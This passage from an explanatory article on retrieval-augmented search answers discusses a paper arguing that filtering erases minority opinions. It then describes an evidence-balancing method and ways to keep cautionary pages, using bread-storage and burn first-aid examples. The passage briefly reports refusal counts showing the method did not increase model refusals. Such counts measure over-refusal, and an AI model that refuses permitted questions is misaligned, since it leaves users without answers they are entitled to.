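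*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to filters, arguing that systems that treat disagreement as noise erase minority views and create a false consensus. Only one of the 36 benchmarks it surveyed tested whether a system could summarize a range of opinions. The objection is convincing for hotel reviews, since guests can reasonably disagree about the same room. It's much weaker for first aid, where a page that recommends ice for a burn is wrong and people should use cool running water.

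Evidence balancing avoids some of these drawbacks because it changes which documents the model receives without banning any. It also didn't increase refusals. Four other language models together refused 24 times in 1,680 answers without the method and 21 times with it.

Search engines could go further and keep the cautionary page along with its label. For the bread article, the answer could say that the article calls refrigerating bread a mistake and recommends a bread box. If the label is uncertain, the system could quote the claim with the sentences around it and let the reader judge. Such a quotation is usually too long for a voice assistant, so a spoken answer might have to leave out the claim and give only the article's advice to use a bread box.
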